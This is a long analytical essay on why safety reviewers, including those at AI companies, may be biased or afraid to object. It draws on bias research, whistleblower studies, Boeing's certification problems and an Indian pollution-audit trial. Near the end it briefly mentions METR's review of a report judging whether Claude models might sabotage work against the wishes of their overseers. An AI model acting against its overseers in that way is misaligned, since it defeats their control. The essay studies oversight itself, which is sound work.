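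### The argument from introspection

Many honest people would say that they never notice their interests affecting their judgement, so their interests don't affect it. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. If my interests were affecting my judgement, I would notice.
2. I have looked, and I notice nothing.
3. Therefore my interests are not affecting my judgement.

The first premise is false, although the conclusion follows from the premises and there is usually no reason to doubt the second. Introspection can reveal the reasons reviewers considered, but not those they would have considered with nothing at stake. In the example of the repeated tests, the reviewer would correctly remember checking every failure carefully.

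People can notice that they are biased and still have a poor idea of how much. The advisers in the company valuation experiment gave an average answer of 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10 when asked how far their role had biased their private estimate. But the sellers' advisers thought that it had raised their figure by only about $0.9 million, and the buyers' advisers thought that it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Together, these amounts account for about $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million.

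People see bias more readily in others than in themselves. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, described eight common biases to 24 Stanford students, including the tendency to let self-interest influence judgements about the greater good. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. Stanford students might have good reason to think they are more careful than most people, so the researchers asked another 30 to compare themselves with their classmates. They rated themselves at 5.05 and the average classmate at 5.85, although the difference was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. Students can't, on average, be less biased than their average classmate, so at least some of these ratings must have been wrong. A survey of 76 airport travellers gave a similar result.

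The students rated themselves as no less prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a task will take. People notice these failings when they happen or soon afterwards, but a reviewer gets no such sign that a favourable reading came from self-interest. Pronin (2007) argues that people rely heavily on introspection to judge their own bias, even though bias tends to occur outside awareness. They also assume that they see things as they are, so they think anyone who disagrees must be biased. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) reports that later studies have found the same pattern, even in children.

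Learning about the bias doesn't seem to reduce it. When Babcock and Loewenstein told participants in the mock lawsuit about it, the bias stayed as large as before. The participants expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Babcock and colleagues had more success when they asked both sides in 23 pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case. The average gap between the plaintiff's and the defendant's guesses was $4,700 in these pairs, compared with about $21,800 in 26 pairs who received no such request, and 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35%. These were business students in a negotiation class, and no one has shown that the exercise works as well on safety reviewers. Still, asking reviewers to write the best case against approval before they give a verdict would take little effort.

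### The opposite mistake

A reviewer's sincere report of noticing no bias is only weak evidence that the reviewer is unbiased, because biased reviewers can sincerely report the same. Suppose that 80% of biased reviewers and 95% of unbiased ones would notice nothing. A reader who thought the two equally likely should then lower the chance of bias only from 50% to about 46% after hearing such a report. Critics sometimes make the opposite mistake and argue that a reviewer must be biased because the reviewer would not notice a bias. The report doesn't support that conclusion, since it makes bias slightly less likely.

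Many people in the experiments may also have been unaffected by their role. Spamann points out that a gap of 30 percentage points between law students on opposite sides would appear if 70% of them would have made the same prediction in either role. The auditors' answers differed by 8 percentage points, and even those working for the company rejected its accounts 71% of the time. By the counterfactual test, this is modest dependence, although working for an investor isn't quite the same as having nothing at stake. Hippel and Hoeppner's replication found a smaller effect, which is another reason not to assume that bias is always large.

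Critics have this blind spot too, since they notice bias in a reviewer more easily than in their own suspicion of the reviewer's employer. To show that a particular reviewer is biased, a critic needs evidence beyond the reviewer's interests. It would help to know whether the reviewer checked favourable results as carefully as unfavourable ones, or whether people with no stake reached the same verdict from the same evidence.

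### Gradual accommodation

Unnoticed bias can turn into deliberate shading in the same person over time. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues suggest that auditors get into trouble one step at a time, a process they call moral seduction. In the first year, an auditor lets through an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow, a judgement that many colleagues would defend. In the second, the client goes slightly over the edge, and the auditor ignores it because objecting would mean questioning last year's decision. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation to avoid admitting the earlier mistakes, and hopes that the client will fix the problem before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and the client are both deliberately covering up what they have done.

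This four-year story is a hypothesis about cases like Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, and the paper doesn't trace a real auditor through the steps. But the story does explain why stopping gets harder. An auditor who objects in the third year immediately disappoints close colleagues and loses income or standing, while an auditor who stays silent risks a worse penalty later. People often prefer a gamble to a certain loss.

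The same process could happen faster at AI companies. At Anthropic's pace of reporting, a reviewer could complete four rounds in 9 to 18 months. A reviewer who accepts a small staff survey as enough evidence in one report would find it awkward to reject a similar survey in the next, when the model is more capable and the same evidence is less reassuring.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues question the usual argument that accounting firms will keep their auditors honest to protect their reputations and avoid being sued by investors for approving false accounts. They agree that firms care about both, but doubt that these distant and uncertain threats can outweigh the immediate rewards of pleasing a client. They add that a 1995 law had reduced American accounting firms' liability in securities fraud cases. The individual auditor's incentives also differ from the firm's, since a career may depend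 on one client. Andersen had an internal group to uphold professional standards, but senior people in the firm overruled its recommendations on Enron.

Andersen's collapse partly supports both sides. The penalty for a bad audit can be enormous, but the prospect of such a penalty did not prevent this one. A list of scandals can't show how often the threat works, though, because audits done properly for fear of a lawsuit don't become scandals. The argument that this threat deters bad audits is most convincing for an auditor who knows that the accounts are false and is deciding whether to sign. It is less convincing for the first year of the story, when the auditor sees nothing to fear because the decision still looks reasonable.

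### What penalties and whistleblower rights can reach

A penalty for dishonesty gives reviewers a reason to report what they believe. A reviewer who concluded that the chance of disaster was 5% but wrote 1% could avoid the penalty by writing 5%. The penalty gives no reason to change the report to a reviewer whose unnoticed bias led them to conclude 1%, because they already believe what they wrote and would expect an investigation to clear them.

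Investigators also have trouble proving unnoticed bias. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues report that at hearings in 2000, members of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, looked for an email or memo proving that an auditor had knowingly given in to a client. Accounting firms and their lobbyists replied that nobody had shown that consulting work for a client had tainted a single audit. They compare this to asking for proof that smoking caused one particular smoker's lung cancer. If most of the bias is unconscious, auditors have no corrupt intentions to write down, so the lack of such a memo is poor evidence that their audits were sound.

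Whistleblower rights have a similar limit. They protect people who know about a problem and want to report it, so they could help the reviewer who wrote 1% under pressure, or an employee who saw a manager remove a finding. A reviewer who has come to believe the reassuring answer has nothing to disclose. A colleague might notice that the reviewer questions every bad result and no good ones, and speak up, but would be reporting a difference of professional opinion. Bias of this kind is much harder to prove than the removal of a finding.

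Penalties can still counter some unnoticed bias if they depend on the outcome rather than on what the reviewer knew. A company that must pay whenever its reviewers miss a serious fault has a reason to bring in people without a stake or have someone repeat the tests that passed, even if all its reviewers feel objective.

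## Fear of dismissal

A company can punish a reviewer for an honest review, which weakens the effect of any penalty for a dishonest one. In safety review, pressure means a penalty that someone can choose to impose on the reviewer because of the verdict, and dismissal is the clearest example. A reviewer who loses a job because the company closed a whole office was not pressured, since approving the assessment would not have saved the job.

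Most penalties are milder than dismissal. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, asked AI companies which forms of retaliation their policies prohibit. Besides dismissal, it listed demotion, poor performance reviews, lower pay, exclusion from meetings or information, harassment and blacklisting within the industry. A manager can also stall a promotion or move the reviewer to another project. Exclusion from meetings also weakens later reviews, because a reviewer can't examine a problem they haven't heard about. Such penalties can pass for ordinary management. Companies often reassign people and promotions are scarce, so a reviewer may never learn whether an unwelcome verdict was the reason.

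### The expected cost of a critical verdict

A reviewer who is deciding whether to object can estimate the average cost of the risk:

expected cost = P(dismissal | critical verdict) × loss from dismissal

The risk of dismissal affects a reviewer's decision only to the extent that objecting raises it. If the reviewer has a 1% chance of losing the job after approving and a 5% chance after objecting, objecting adds four percentage points to the risk.

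Suppose this reviewer earns $300,000 a year and would need six months to find an equally good job, so dismissal would cost $150,000. If objecting adds 4 percentage points to the chance of dismissal, the expected cost is $6,000. Objecting might also add 30 percentage points to the chance of missing a promotion worth $60,000 over the next few years, at an expected cost of $18,000. In this invented case, the mild penalty deters the reviewer three times as strongly as the severe one because the manager is much more likely to use it.

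Reviewers also risk dismissal repeatedly, while a whistleblower usually risks it once. If each objection carries a 4% risk of dismissal, someone who objects ten times has about a one in three chance of being dismissed. But objecting is part of a reviewer's job, so a manager should be less surprised by it and may be less inclined to punish it.

How likely a reviewer is to be fired depends mainly on who can fire them and whether the verdict hurts that person. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) explains that American employment is "at will" by default, which means that an employer can dismiss a worker for any reason unless a legal exception applies. Dismissal is less likely if the reviewer would be hard to replace, the verdict is anonymous, or the manager expects a lawsuit. A separate reporting line can also lower the risk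 by taking the power to fire away from the people under review.

How much a reviewer would lose by being dismissed depends on their circumstances. Someone with three job offers loses little. Savings make the loss easier to bear, though they don't reduce it. A foreign researcher in the United States on an H-1B visa, the main work visa for skilled employees, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Some employees would also forfeit equity. Legal protection can reduce both the probability of dismissal and the resulting loss, if a court can order the employer to pay compensation or give the job back.

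The same objection can have much worse consequences for one reviewer than for another in the same office. A reviewer will still object if the reasons to object, such as conscience or the harm at stake, outweigh those consequences. Fear should therefore change verdicts most often in borderline cases, where the reviewer can't be sure that an objection would prevent any harm.

### What happened to employees who exposed fraud

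*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with assets of more than $750 million. Each had led to a shareholder lawsuit that passed several tests meant to remove frivolous claims. The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the fraud, and in 27 cases it was an employee.

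About ten of those 27 employees hid their identity. Of the 17 or so who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Many told reporters they would not expose a fraud again. Journalists who exposed frauds had much less to fear from publicity, and 75% of them signed their stories.

These figures could understate the danger, because employees who expected the harshest retaliation presumably kept quiet and so are missing from the sample. They could also overstate it, because the sample leaves out employees whose complaints led the company to fix the problem quietly, and the accounts of retaliation come from the employees themselves. Among the named employees, 29% had also sued for wrongful dismissal. Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether those people lost their jobs for speaking up or spoke up to get back at the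 company for dismissing them.

*How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, a larger study by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, found more moderate losses. It looked at up to 1,168 people who had sued their employers under the False Claims Act, an American law that pays whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers when it has been defrauded. According to the lawsuits, employers fired the whistleblower in more than a third of cases, harassed them in about 16%, threatened them in about 10% and demoted them in about 6%. In 21% of cases there was no retaliation.

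Researchers could trace the careers of 89 whistleblowers on a networking site. On average, these whistleblowers found a new job within about a year. The new job was at least as good as the old one for 52% and worse for 10%, while another 21% became self-employed. One, five and ten years after the lawsuit, whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower than those of similar employees at the same firms, a difference of about $5,500 to $6,500 a year. This estimate is rough because the income data came from the neighbourhoods where people lived.

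That average includes whistleblowers whose employers did not retaliate, so it is closer to the expected loss from speaking up than to the loss from dismissal. The losses fell mostly on rank-and-file employees, while whistleblowers in middle and upper management did not appear to lose much.

Rewards can overcome some of the fear of dismissal. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a reward because the government is a large customer, but only 14% in other industries. Lawsuits in healthcare were also less likely to be frivolous, so the rewards don't seem to have led to many false accusations.

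### Making dismissal cheaper

Studies of whistleblowers can't show how many people stayed silent. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) approached that question through American unemployment insurance. When benefits rise sharply, losing a job costs a worker less, but the probability of being fired stays roughly the same.

After large increases in unemployment benefits, employees filed more complaints about workplace safety with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so many of the extra complaints must have had substance. The effect was concentrated in firms with weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation was more likely. This pattern is consistent with fear having kept people quiet, because higher benefits make little difference to someone who was never at risk of dismissal. *The effects of retaliation costs on employee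 whistleblowing*, another version of the study, estimates in its abstract that a law which completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. This is an extrapolation, since no benefit increase makes up for everything a person loses with a job.

*Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2021) examines harassment charges filed with the American agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work. When unemployment rose in a state and industry, the agency judged a larger share of charges to have merit. After North Carolina cut its unemployment insurance by half, that share rose by over 30%. Victims with weaker cases had apparently stopped coming forward, so the agency received stronger charges on average but never heard about some real harassment. A dependent reviewer's objections likewise become rarer but more reliable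 when the reviewer has more to lose from dismissal.

Protection from dismissal can also make workplaces safer. Johnson and colleagues compared injury rates in American states whose courts adopted an exception to at-will employment at different times, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. The exception forbids employers to fire people for reporting wrongdoing or claiming compensation for an injury. It reduced workplace injuries and illnesses by 11–13%, beginning the year after adoption. The reduction was larger in unionised workplaces, perhaps because unions help people use their rights.

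Most workers in these studies had far less money and fewer options than an AI researcher, and a few hundred dollars a week in benefits would hardly affect the decisions of someone on a very high salary. The studies are good evidence that the cost of losing a job affects what employees report, but they don't show how large the effect is for safety reviewers. They also deal mostly with people who already knew of a problem, whereas a reviewer has to decide whether there is one.

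### Boeing's certifying engineers

Boeing is a closer comparison. More than 1,000 of its employees review the safety of its aircraft for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization. They approve designs, witness tests and inspect manufacturing for the FAA, but Boeing pays their salaries.

Several surveys have found pressure at Boeing. DeFazio and Larsen, who chaired the congressional committee and subcommittee that investigated the 737 MAX after two fatal crashes, cite an internal Boeing survey from November 2016. In it, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2021, according to Bloomberg, the FAA found that 35% of the Boeing employees it interviewed raised conflicts of interest and a lack of independence. That result gets more attention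 than such a small sample justifies. Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues* reports that the FAA spoke to only 32 of about 1,400 staff, so 35% means about 11 people. Even if the FAA had chosen the 32 at random, the true share could easily have been between 20% and 50%. In its letter, the FAA called for more fact-finding and suggested an anonymous survey of the whole unit.

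Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* reports that the FAA responded by renewing Boeing's delegated powers for three years instead of the usual five and asking for better protection of certifying staff from interference. Boeing had already agreed in 2021 to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations of undue pressure on certifying staff in South Carolina.

A law that Congress passed in 2020 had already called for a much larger inquiry. An expert panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, used seven surveys and held over 250 interviews. It published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The panel found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation by reorganising the certifying unit, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about salary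 and temporary layoffs. Certifying staff told the panel that managers had changed their behaviour towards them and given them new assignments they had not asked for. An engineer's company supervisor, who influenced the engineer's pay and career, could also take part in the annual audit of the engineer's certification work.

Boeing's system for reporting safety concerns had a similar weakness. Managers who decided employees' pay, promotion and discipline might also have to investigate safety reports from within the same chain of command, which made some employees hesitate to report. Many doubted that the company's anonymous channel was really anonymous. Yet employees generally preferred to tell their own managers about safety problems, which suggests that fear of managers was far from universal.

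A dispute over the Boeing 777 and 787 airliners shows how a penalty milder than dismissal can work. The account comes from SPEEA (2024), the engineers' union, which was pursuing a complaint against Boeing at the time. In 2022, two certifying engineers insisted that Boeing redo an analysis of onboard computer networks to comply with new FAA guidance. Managers objected to the expense and delay. After nearly six months, the engineers won with the FAA's support. At their next performance reviews, they received identical negative evaluations, which at Boeing affect raises, promotions and the risk of layoff. The union says their manager admitted giving the low ratings at the request of the managers who had to redo the work. One engineer quit. Boeing told the other that the case met neither the legal definition of retaliation nor the threshold for interference.

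If the union is right, the pressure did not change the verdict it was meant to punish, but it gives the next engineer a reason to hesitate before holding out for six months. The union's account and the panel's findings are not entirely independent, because the union official who speaks for the engineers in the press release also sat on the panel.

The evidence from Boeing shows that many reviewers believed they could suffer for an unfavourable decision, but not how many decisions changed as a result. Boeing gave the panel no measurements of whether its protections worked, so the company may not have known either. The FAA announced in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it had accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations. But pressure to deliver aircraft continued. In a May 2024 Boeing survey obtained by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee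 on Investigations (2024), only 47% of employees agreed that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards.

### Two cases from 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team responsible for controlling future superhuman AI, and accused him of leaking information. In June he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comments after removing sensitive details. He had earlier sent board members a memo criticising the company's security, and he said OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason it fired him rather than warning him. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised led to his dismissal.

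Outsiders still can't tell which account is right, and most of his colleagues probably couldn't either. But an employee who thought there was even a one in four chance that the memo got Aschenbrenner fired would have to raise their estimate of their own risk of being fired for criticism. Nearly everyone breaks some minor rule at work, so a company that wants to remove a critic can usually find another reason. This also makes false accusations of retaliation easy, because a critic fired for breaking a serious rule can claim that the criticism was the real reason.

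In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the dangers of AI were not yet regulated.

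Six of the thirteen signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee of either company who signed by name worked at Google DeepMind. With so few people, this is weak evidence of a difference between the companies, but the current OpenAI staff plainly thought that signing openly would harm them.

### Whistleblower law in late 2026

California has since covered part of the gap with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop the most advanced AI, a description that fits internal safety reviewers almost exactly. The company may not retaliate against these employees for reporting certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside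 the company. An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway, which makes it harder to fire a critic and give another reason.

The main limit of SB 53 is that it protects employees only if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Much of what a good reviewer says meets neither condition. METR, for example, agreed with Anthropic that one risk was very low but objected that the evidence did not establish it. An employee who criticised the company's argument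 in the same way might have no protection under SB 53 if a manager took offence.

Federal law leaves bigger gaps. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an analysis by a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, warns that existing laws may not cover some safety concerns, especially outside California. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protects only whistleblowers who report to the securities regulator. This is a problem for reviewers, who normally report their verdicts to their own employer. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would protect reports made inside the company and offer reinstatement and double back pay, but Congress had not passed it as of January 2026, according to AIWI.

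The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It explicitly prohibits many mild penalties, including withheld promotions, transfers of duties and negative performance reviews. Once employees show that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that the harm was justified on other grounds. But the directive protects people who report breaches of law, so a reviewer who simply finds an argument unconvincing may again be unprotected.

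How much these laws reduce fear depends on enforcement. Under the federal bill, complaints would go first to the Department of Labor, whose Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) already handles retaliation complaints under many laws. Carrier Management (2022) reports that OSHA decided 2,263 complaints under the main workplace safety law in fiscal 2021, finding merit in 21 (fewer than 1%) and dismissing 54%. Many of the unsuccessful complaints may have been weak, but an employee who knows these figures will not expect much help. Johnson and colleagues point out that employers who violate the workplace safety law's ban on retaliation face no fines.

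Other laws have a mixed record for a similar reason. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the whistleblower protections Congress passed in 2002, after Enron's collapse, led employees to expose more fraud. In the study of workplace injuries, laws passed by state legislatures had little effect on average but worked better where the penalties were larger. The exception adopted by courts was more effective, and it allowed employees to claim punitive damages, which can be very large. An employer with billions of dollars at stake in a release would probably give little weight to the risk of paying one engineer's back wages.

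### What AI companies promise

Anthropic promises to protect employees who report that it has not complied with its Responsible Scaling Policy. They can report anonymously and can choose between at least two recipients. If the complaint is about the officer in charge of the policy, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company also promises not to impose non-disparagement agreements (which forbid people to criticise a company) that would discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns.

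These promises are stronger for a whistleblower than for a reviewer. A reviewer who thinks a risk report followed every procedure but reached the wrong conclusion has no noncompliance to report. Their criticism goes into the internal comments, which reach the board and the oversight trust as well as the executives, so the executives could not easily suppress it. But the reviewer may not feel any safer knowing that more people in power have read it.

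In January 2026, AIWI called OpenAI's published 13-page whistleblowing policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company. The policy treats AI safety as a separate category of concern, with its own route for expert review. In retaliation cases, someone checks on the employee again 30 to 45 days after the case closes. This could catch a quick dismissal but would miss a poor performance review six months later. AIWI also doubts that employees could enforce the policy in court where no statute applies, because American employment contracts typically let the company dismiss them at will.

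The Future of Life Institute's survey found the same weakness in other companies' policies. Four companies answered its question about specific protections. Three said their policies set out disciplinary consequences for people who retaliate, and two of those also described a procedure for investigating claims. None said its policy specified a remedy for the victim, such as compensation or reinstatement. The policies may therefore make dismissal less likely, but they do nothing definite to reduce the loss it causes. Three companies answered a question about agreements that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. Two said theirs limited public disclosure but not reports to regulators, and one said it had no such restrictions.

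AIWI advises employees to consult a lawyer before raising serious concerns internally. It cites research that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported inside the company. This figure alone does not show that internal reporting is riskier than external reporting. If over 90% of whistleblowers report internally, the figure would be just as high even if both kinds of reporting were equally risky.

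### Do sought-after researchers have anything to fear?

Many people think that safety staff at AI companies can speak freely because the companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. A prominent researcher could find another well-paid job within weeks, so they would lose little if dismissed. Dismissal is unlikely, because the company would find that person hard to replace and might face a public scandal. If both the chance of dismissal and the resulting loss are small, the expected loss from speaking up is small too. The finding that whistleblowers in middle and upper management lost little income also supports this argument.

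Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is a good example of an employee speaking openly about the dangers of his industry. *AISN #81* (September 2026), a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reported that he had publicly put the risk of human extinction from AI above 10% within a decade. Few employees of any company would dare to say something like that about their industry, and he said it while working at Anthropic.

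But Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk. His estimate was about where the technology might lead, and Anthropic itself warns of serious dangers from AI. The estimate did not contradict the company's case for releasing any particular model. Freedom to talk about extinction is some evidence of a tolerant employer, but it is weak evidence that a reviewer could safely say in public that the next release should not go ahead.

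Other staff have been more guarded. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The employees, who spoke anonymously, were judging specific systems, much as a safety reviewer has to. They may have stayed anonymous because they feared dismissal, but they may also have signed confidentiality agreements or wanted to avoid embarrassing colleagues they liked.

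Others spoke openly only as they left. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and, according to the Center for AI Safety, warned that neither his employer nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

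It is hard to tell from a resignation whether the person feared dismissal. Someone afraid to criticise an employer would wait until after leaving to do so publicly, but so might someone who had argued freely inside the company for years, lost the argument and no longer wanted to help. Someone willing to give up the job also can't have been very afraid of losing it. These cases show more clearly that the public heard the criticisms only when the critics were about to lose their access to the evidence.

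Sought-after researchers may also have reasons to stay silent that a job offer from elsewhere wouldn't remove. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI, and a researcher who moves to a university or a nonprofit may lose access to the unreleased models they wanted to study. Someone who joined a company to make its systems safer may fear losing influence over them more than losing a salary. Such people can persuade themselves that staying quiet about one release will let them do more good on the next. A manager can exploit this fear without firing anyone, by leaving the reviewer out of decision-making meetings.

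Fame also varies widely within a safety team. A junior reviewer on a work visa, with few publications and a year's experience, may do much of the detailed checking and have far more reason to fear dismissal than the team's leader. If that reviewer softens a finding before it reaches the leader, the leader can speak freely and still pass on a verdict shaped by the reviewer's fear. A company could look for this by collecting comments on the same draft report twice, once with names and once anonymously, and comparing the number of serious objections.

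## Outside reviewers who can lose the client

An AI company can stop working with an outside reviewer's organisation, even though it can't fire the reviewer. It can decline to hire the reviewer again, withhold the models and documents needed for the next review, or switch to a more lenient reviewer. If it does any of these because of the reviewer's verdict, it is applying the same kind of pressure as when it fires an employee for reaching one.

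A company can control an outside reviewer by paying it, choosing it and deciding what it gets to see. A company that hires a consultant does all three, but in other arrangements it may do only one or two. A charity may fund a reviewer that the company chose, and a law may open the company's files to a reviewer that the company did not choose. A reviewer that takes no fee can therefore still have a lot to lose if the company controls its appointment or its access.

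A reviewing firm that loses a client usually loses a smaller share of its income than an employee who loses a job. If twenty clients pay a firm equal amounts, it loses 5% of its income when one leaves. But when the firm publishes an objection to one client's work, the other nineteen can read it too, and a firm known for being strict may miss out on contracts without learning why.

Competition can produce lenient reviews even if no reviewer changes a verdict to please anyone. Suppose there are three honest reviewers, and one would approve a system if its chance of causing a disaster were below 1%, another below 2% and the third below 3%. A company whose system has a 2.5% chance can hire the third and get a sincere approval. None of the three is dependent by the counterfactual test, but the company in effect chose the verdict by picking the reviewer. If the stricter reviewers then lose work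 and raise their limits to win it back, they become dependent.

### A trial with factory auditors

The best evidence on what happens when companies lose control over who audits them and how the auditors are paid comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform there for two years with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit by a firm they chose and paid. The auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution in the waste water and boiler smoke, and report the readings to the regulator.

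The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the readings.

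The trial covered 473 factories in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
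- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of these, so the researchers could compare reported and measured pollution in both groups.

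Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke. When the colleges measured, 59% exceeded it. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The reform reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

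These figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly a pass indicated compliance. If auditors never reported a legal reading as illegal, they passed about 65% of illegal readings under the old system and about 14% under the new one. A legal reading was therefore about 1.5 times as likely to pass as an illegal one under the old system, and about 7 times as likely under the new one.

Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. The improvement therefore can't have come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

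Factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. These factories had the most to fear from accurate reports, since the regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for extreme violations. The overall effect depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the old system. Capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

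### Which part of the reform worked

The trial shows that the whole package had these effects, but every factory in the reformed group got all the parts, so it can't show whether central payment or random assignment would have worked alone. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would do much in isolation. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with central payment, and without back-checks an auditor could pocket the higher fee or accept a side payment.

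Some evidence hints at which parts of the reform mattered. Reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonus began. But the bonus started for all these factories at once, so another change at the same time could have caused the rise. There is also tentative evidence that auditors under the old system became more accurate after a surprise back-check of one of their clients. Extra income alone does not explain the improvement, because audit firms that worked under both systems had the extra money and still misreported under the old one.

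Reformers should be careful about applying these results to AI. A college can check a pollution reading by measuring again, but no such check can settle whether the argument in a risk report is convincing. Much of the misreporting in Gujarat must also have been deliberate, since an auditor who invents a reading knows it. Rewarding accuracy may do less to reduce bias that reviewers don't notice in themselves.

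The trial also did not test the effect of letting companies control their reviewers' access. The law already required factories to submit an audit, and those that didn't risked closure, although roughly 30% submitted none in a given year. An AI company that dislikes its reviewer can often stop sharing information.

### A reviewer that takes no fee

METR depends on AI companies much more for access than for money. Most of its income comes from donors, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of the companies that develop the most advanced AI. It does accept a large amount of free access to these companies' models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

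METR's policy on employees' donations used to be looser. Beth Barnes of METR wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to such gifts if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. She gave this and the free model access as examples of METR's conflicting incentives. METR no longer accepts such gifts, but it still gets free model access.

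A reviewer can work without a fee and still need the company's cooperation. For example, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 under an unpaid agreement. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 tests, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and it had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could then review and edit METR's summary, and METR signed off on the final text.

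### The review of the pilot report

METR has described its October 2025 review in unusual detail. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against the wishes of the people in charge of them. An earlier draft raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic answered many of these and revised its report, so the published review raised fewer issues, 9 minor and 3 significant, some of them new.

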